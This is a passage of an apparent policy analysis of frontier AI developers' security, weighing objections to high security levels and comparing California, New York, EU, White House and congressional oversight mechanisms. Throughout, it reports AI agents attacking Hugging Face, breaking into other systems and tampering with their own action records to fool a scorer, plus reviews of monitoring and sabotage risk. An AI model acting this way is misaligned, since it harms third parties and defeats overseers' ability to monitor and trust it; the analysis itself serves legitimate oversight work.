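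This objection is convincing for a blog's publishing system, where H is small and SL4 would waste money. It is less convincing for staff accounts and test environments. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI's own agents reached its stored secrets. A list of known incidents also leaves out cases where a thief copied something valuable and kept it secret.

So the objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. A developer needs its strongest defences only on systems from which someone could reach the weights or the most valuable methods. But it may not know which systems those are. OpenAI, for example, learned from outsiders what could be reached through its help forum.

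### Whether AI adds much to what skilled attackers can do

Trent argues that ordinary security failures explain the OpenAI breach, and the NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Both points also count against the argument that a developer's security should match the capabilities it warns about. On this view, developers need to do ordinary security well, and talk of matching the models' abilities distracts them from it.

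One counterargument is that speed matters even when the methods are old. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in hours, where a human hacker would have needed weeks. An attacker who needs three weeks for each target can attack about 17 in a year, while one who needs a day can attack 365. If the chance of success is the same, the faster attacker will have about 21 times as many victims without using any new techniques.

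If skilled attackers could already do all this without AI, a developer with valuable weights needed defences against them before the models arrived. The objection therefore weakens the link between the warnings and the required level of security without lowering that level.

The two sides recommend many of the same measures. Dalton told the conference that agents "ultimately are bounded by the privileges they can obtain", which is a reason to limit permissions and divide networks into separate parts. Good security teams did both long before AI. The two sides differ mainly over whether this will be enough. Dalton thinks that if each gain in model intelligence helps attackers more than defenders, the situation will become "unsustainable".

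### Whether SL4 and SL5 are achievable in time

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post from spring 2026, puts frontier developers at about SL3 and proposes a minimum level of security strong enough to stop the SL4 class of attacker. To limit the cost, developers would start with the models they use internally that are riskier than their best public one, including versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief might gain most from these models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

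The post cites a UK government assessment that AI's abilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, so a developer that began a two-year security project when it first felt threatened would finish it when AI was far more capable than at the start.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI manager who criticised the company's security in a 2023 memo, wanted developers to start even earlier. In Situational Awareness (2024), he conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter. But he argued that developers were already inventing the methods behind much more powerful models, so those methods needed the highest security years before the models existed.

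Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy, makes the fullest case for staged measures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his personal views, Karnofsky (2026) sees no plausible way for a company to protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years unless it pauses development, potentially for years, or restricts its models so severely that the effect is similar. He would rather set ambitious but achievable targets and get as much safety as possible for each unit of "business pain".

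Drawing on experience inside Anthropic, Karnofsky says that in its push to meet the ASL-3 standard, the company put a lot of effort into protecting weights, especially by limiting outgoing data, and perhaps too little into the "unsexy" side of security. The leaks of the following months fit that worry, since better protection for weights would not have stopped Anthropic from publishing its own drafts and source code.

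A strict matching rule can also distort the warnings. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to pause, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked the relevant abilities. This is a serious problem for any argument based on what developers say about their own models. An outside evaluator could make the judgement instead, though the developer would still control much of what the evaluator saw.

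Anthropic's timetable suggests that its security could fall behind its models' capabilities. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. It aims to finish a broad strengthening of its internal systems by July 2027. It doubts that networks isolated from the outside world are feasible within the next year or two, and the SL5 Standard's target is 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, on the current path, automated research will probably arrive before SL5.

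A developer that cannot reach SL5 can still have good reason to reach SL4, and it can prepare for a level before it needs it. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. That is about as long as Anthropic's head start with Mythos Preview, so a developer that waited until it had a dangerous model to decide might finish just as attackers got an equally capable one. To finish sooner, it would have to decide earlier, based on a forecast.

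A developer can also hold back a model until its own security matches the model's capabilities. OpenAI partly did this in August, when it slowed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Staged measures also have a weakness, because a company that sets its own targets can move them. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It had a good reason, as it wanted to put people on more basic improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal, although it had not focused on bringing physical security to the same level. thezvi adds that many people had made important decisions based on the promises Anthropic gave up in February.

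### The cost in research speed

The trade-off between security and speed was mostly theoretical until this summer, when, according to Axios, Dalton announced at Black Hat that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

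On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and that many research jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. It estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitored work that used to take ten weeks would take twelve on the same machines.

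Anthropic, by contrast, said in the same month that its own models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies could both be right, because they were judging different models after different incidents.

Developers worry that a company that slows down alone will lose to less careful rivals. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy, and Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. He also thinks a pause would not necessarily alarm governments, because a company may be unable for a long time to show whether its models are safe or dangerous.

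But a developer can also lose its lead through theft. Let L be its lead over the thief, d the delay that better security causes, and p the chance of a theft that the security would prevent. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the delay pays for itself when

d < p × L

With a lead of six months, a two-week delay is worthwhile if it prevents a theft that was more than about 8% likely. With a lead of one month, the theft would have to be nearly 50% likely. A two-year delay is never worthwhile on this measure, because even a certain theft would erase a lead of only six months. The calculation therefore supports measures like OpenAI's August pause, as well as Karnofsky's position against stopping for years.

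It also leaves out everyone except the developer. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own lead will spend too little on security. Gekker and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their interviews with experts. They recommend public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, and they rank a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI as the field's most important priority.

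Common rules would reduce the disadvantage to a developer that slows down while its rivals don't. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide requirements that would determine when companies may continue scaling. This answers the objection only if the rivals accept the rules, and some of the strongest open-weight developers are in China.

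### Secrecy, research and public scrutiny

Strong security limits what a developer's own researchers can see, and outsiders can see even less. Anthropic removes some passages from the roadmap it publishes, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers.

Those who favour openness can point to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motives, and they could check its explanation only because OpenAI shared its records. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for stronger security but also objects that the riskiest internal models get little or no outside scrutiny.

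A second argument for openness is that defenders also need capable models, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused its requests. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It believes wider access could make flaws easier to find and fix, and so shift the economics in defenders' favour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. The August letter describes the worldwide spread of hacking ability as a possible "net positive", on the grounds that no single company should control the future.

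Security conflicts with outside scrutiny less than it seems to. A developer can publish what its model can do and which attackers its defences are meant to stop, without revealing how those defences work. It can also show confidential material to reviewers who then publish their conclusions. The harm to research is harder to avoid, because researchers share ideas through the same conversations and documents through which those ideas leak.

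If a model needs SL4 because a thief would do so much harm with it, its developer can't consistently release the weights to everyone. Supporters of open release have to argue either that release adds little harm, perhaps because similar models are already available, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 suggests that even an open-weight developer sees some risk in releasing such a model.

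### What would change people's minds

Sceptics and believers disagree most about how well AI agents would do against a network that people are monitoring. AISI's hardened range had no human defenders or cloud services. If new models still broke into a range that had both, SL3 would look too weak for a frontier developer. If the defenders caught nearly every attempt, Trent's emphasis on ordinary security would look right.

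The longer a thief would otherwise have to wait for an equal model, the more protection the weights need. Epoch AI put that wait at six to seven months. If it shrank to a few weeks, developers would do better to spend their money on protecting accounts, code and test environments. If it grew to two years, the case for protecting the weights at SL4 or SL5 would be much stronger. Models that could help make weapons might need that level of protection either way.

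Anthropic may soon be able to settle part of the argument over how much productivity developers would lose to stronger security. It has been running real work in a prototype of an extremely secure environment to measure the loss, but has not published the result. A 5% loss would make it hard to justify staying below SL4 for the sake of speed, while a 50% loss would support Karnofsky's position.

How rivals respond is the best test of whether it is futile for one developer to slow down alone. If they adopt restrictions like OpenAI's, or accept common requirements, a careful company loses less by slowing down than it fears. If they use its pauses to overtake it, companies will be reluctant to slow down again without a law. It would also be hard to dismiss a developer's warnings as marketing if it kept its research jobs paused while a competitor launched a better model.

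A developer could find out whether peripheral systems matter by letting outside testers start from its forum, its website or a supplier's account, and publishing how far they got. Repeated failures by the testers would support the view that most leaks are minor, but a single route to the model weights would refute it for that company.

Which side is right in the dispute over secrecy depends on whether developers keep giving investigators access as they tighten security. If developers start citing security as a reason to refuse access, the advocates of openness will have been right to worry.

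## Who holds developers to their security promises

Developers wrote most of the security promises described so far, and they can also rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. For outsiders to hold a company to a promise, four things have to be in place:

1. a requirement clear enough that people can tell whether the developer has met it
2. a check by somebody the developer doesn't control
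3. a duty to disclose failures
4. a consequence for failing

Restaurants in many cities face all four. Hygiene rules set a maximum temperature for the fridge, an inspector measures it, the restaurant has to display the result, and the city can close the kitchen. Each part depends on the others, because an inspector needs a rule to apply and the threat of closure has little effect if nobody inspects.

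A requirement can also leave out the systems where incidents begin. Most known incidents at AI developers began in peripheral systems, so a rule that protected only model weights would have done little to prevent them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

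No other item on the list concerns keeping intruders out. This clause covers source code, training methods, websites, staff accounts and suppliers only if someone could use them to reach the weights. The law doesn't define "unreleased". It makes more sense to read it as weights that the public can't download, which would include those of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. If it meant models not yet on sale, the duty would end on launch day, when the weights are still well worth stealing.

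The law sets no minimum level of security, but it makes a developer's own framework binding. OpenAI's governance framework covers customer data, networks and devices as well as weights, so OpenAI might face a penalty for breaking a promise about any of them. However, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for letting developers set and change their own standard. A developer that makes a material change only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

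SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but doesn't require an outside inspection. The developer chooses the third parties and what they look at.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The narrow definition covers theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a foreign government could steal a developer's best model and the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. It also covers loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

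On that reading, Anthropic did not have to report its two leaks or the group that used Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did not have to report Hacktron's attack. The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear case, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether a scorer counts as monitoring.

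Even when a developer files a report, the public will not see it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The state's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymized. Employees can also expose problems, and the law forbids retaliation against those who report certain dangers or violations. But it protects only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who runs the company website.

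The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A fine alone makes a precaution worthwhile only if

q × F > C

where q is the chance that the state catches and proves the violation, F is the fine and C is the cost of the precaution. With F at $1 million, a single fine can't justify a precaution that costs more than that, even if the state catches every violation. OpenAI's new monitoring, which needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches, almost certainly costs more. The law may still influence developers through bad publicity, or through a case involving many violations.

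New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows that the act has the same gap as California's law. A developer's framework must address protections for unreleased weights, but theft of weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, whereas California's law allows 15 days.

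The larger difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can write rules to implement the act, so it could specify what a framework must contain. California's agency has no such broad power. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. ARI had preferred New York's original bill because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just a description of them.

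DWT warns that both laws are also prime targets for an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike the two state laws, it requires the protection itself, and it covers the buildings and machines the model runs on. It does not mention websites, forums or suppliers.

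A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains in more detail what "adequate" means. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Each signatory must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders. OpenAI names no attackers in its published governance framework, though it could have named some to regulators in confidence.

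The Code's security measures include defences against malware and against people who trick staff into giving them access. These defences cover employees' accounts and devices, so the Code applies to more of a developer's peripheral systems than the American laws do. Their purpose is still to protect the model, so the Code would not cover a store of draft blog posts unless an intruder could get from there to something more important.

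A signatory doesn't have to apply these measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption fits the idea of matching security to harm, but it doesn't account for the fact that a strong open-weight model gives attackers a better tool.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, even if nobody was hurt. Regulators don't have to publish the report.

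The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, and even a 5% chance of it would justify spending $30 million on precautions. The power to fine took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it's too early to judge how the Commission will use it.

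*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement on security, because only the European rules require any particular quality of protection.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outsider assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

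This is the only American arrangement now in effect that calls for an outside auditor, but its controls mainly concern what models can do and how they behave. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the signatories promised to work to stop their AI tools from trying to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The attack on Hugging Face closely fits that description. Neither account mentions a promise to protect weights, staff accounts or websites from human intruders, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without looking at its help forum.

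The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt at least basic company rules for the controls |
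| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the audits. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but the companies could also write standards that they already meet. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording about the board is weaker still, since a company only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI already has such a committee, which it said was overseeing its review of the July attack.

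Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He has also considered a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment. That risk may still motivate companies to meet their deadlines, because six competitors share the same public dates and a latecomer will be easy to spot.

An executive order from June created another voluntary scheme. According to CGTN (2026), it told three parts of the government to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws. This may make developers safer, but it doesn't require them to do anything.

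### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three main proposals in Congress is law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would close the largest gap in the state laws. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights", even if no one is hurt, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Trahan's office. A new official in the Commerce Department would receive incident reports, set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license private organisations to verify them. Licensing would give the government some control over who counts as an independent checker, which the White House Accord leaves to the companies.

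The bill's effect on state law has changed more than once. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft it grew out of would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The July version would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients. By December, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and that the revised FRONTIER Act set no binding federal safety standards.

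Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give the government considerable power over developers at launch, but the requirement would not cover a model in internal use, such as the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator already in place could have asked on 27 June why staff were letting a test continue after an alert. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This matters because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Liability would do less about a developer's own leaks, because the company is often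 the main victim. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

### What outside reviewers have checked

Developers invited most of the outside checks so far. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack, has done several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that they use internally. METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and later a revised one, so METR could comment on passages that the public could not read.

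In October, METR reviewed part of a newer Anthropic report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because its safeguards were good. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

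That last finding is a good argument for outside review, since a reader of the public version would have been too confident about the monitoring. But the review barely covers intruders. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page report covers three threats: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. None is a break-in by an outsider, though stolen credentials or weights could make any of them worse.

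The investigation of OpenAI's July incident went deeper, but OpenAI set its terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states them openly:

- OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
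- OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. METR could say whether it thought that anything important was missing.
- METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

METR and its partner, Redwood Research, did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. They had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work, too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

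OpenAI deserves some credit too. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The investigators still publicly contradicted OpenAI about why the agents attacked, so the company's right to redact did not let it control their conclusions.

A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The commenter suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents if companies won't agree to it. METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There seems to be little reason to let an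 AI developer choose which period investigators examine, since an airline can't do so after an accident.

None of these reviews rates how well a developer would withstand a human attacker. For the security certificates that OpenAI lists in its governance framework, outside auditors do check that a company has certain controls and uses them. But a certificate doesn't translate into one of RAND's levels, so customers can't use it to compare how OpenAI and Anthropic would fare against the same criminal gang. Hacktron's attack was the closest thing to a public test of OpenAI's defences.

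### How long disclosure took

The time between a failure and its disclosure has two parts:

total delay = time to notice + time to tell

Legal deadlines apply only to the second part. Apart from New York's rule about reasonable belief, they run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors badly can report an incident long after it happened without missing a deadline.

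On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It disclosed its part the next day. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder. If the deadlines described above had all applied, New York's would have expired on 23 July, the EU Code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August.

But OpenAI's first statement was far from complete. A week later, the company added that its agents had used accounts on four other services. At the Black Hat conference on 5 August, it described the intrusion into its own systems, and it disclosed the missed alert of 27 June in its technical report on 26 August. Even then, as Forlini noted, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Some of this delay is reasonable, because investigators need time and victims should hear first. Most people would probably rather have a partial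 account the next day than a full one after five weeks.

The incidents at Irregular became public more slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models broke into real systems in May, and that Irregular says it told the four developers in late July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases separately, and Google's became public last, on 18 September. California's 15-day limit probably didn't apply, since nobody was injured. If it had, it would have run out more than a month before Google's case became public.

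The staggered announcements also changed how people understood the problem. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models looks like a problem with what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a problem with how companies manage suppliers. For weeks, the public mostly heard the first explanation. A shared incident report from Irregular in July would have corrected it and might have prompted other customers to check their own test environments.

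Governments have also learned of breaches late. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Under a 72-hour reporting deadline, the government would have known roughly two months sooner if OpenAI knew of the breach in July. If OpenAI learned of it only in September, it needed better monitoring.

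### Consequences so far

In late August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, as Axios reported. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, not a penalty, but it can require OpenAI to hand over records that it would not have given to invited reviewers. An attorney general doesn't need a special AI law to open an investigation. No frontier developer is publicly known to have been fined over any of the incidents described here.

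The most expensive consequences so far are ones OpenAI imposed on itself. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it locked away the prototype's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also postponed the release of its Astra model, partly because of that model's own hacking ability. These delays probably cost far more than the $1 million that California could seek for a violation. But OpenAI decided how long they would last, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

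Security failures that did not involve a rogue model have drawn less official attention. No public investigation is known to have followed Anthropic's leaks or Hacktron's attack, even though Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code. The table shows how each mechanism does on the four tests.

| Mechanism | Stated security requirement | Outside check | Duty to disclose failures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
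| California's SB 53, in force | Describe protection of unreleased weights; comply with own framework | None required | To the state within 15 days; theft of weights only if someone is hurt | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same; a state office can add rules | State office monitors compliance | To the state within 72 hours; same limit on theft of weights | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
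| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | "Adequate" protection of model and infrastructure; the Code reaches some staff accounts and devices | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | To the AI Office; within five days for serious breaches under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Controls on models' behaviour; companies' own minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Auditor that the company hires by 31 December 2026 | To a board committee | Embarrassment |
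| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, not law | No binding federal safety standards in the revised FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations in all three | Any theft of weights, in FRONTIER's July version | Government could block dangerous models; liability to third parties under SAFE AI |
| Reviews by invitation, such as METR's | None | Yes, within limits the developer accepts | Reviewers publish; OpenAI could redact | Bad publicity |
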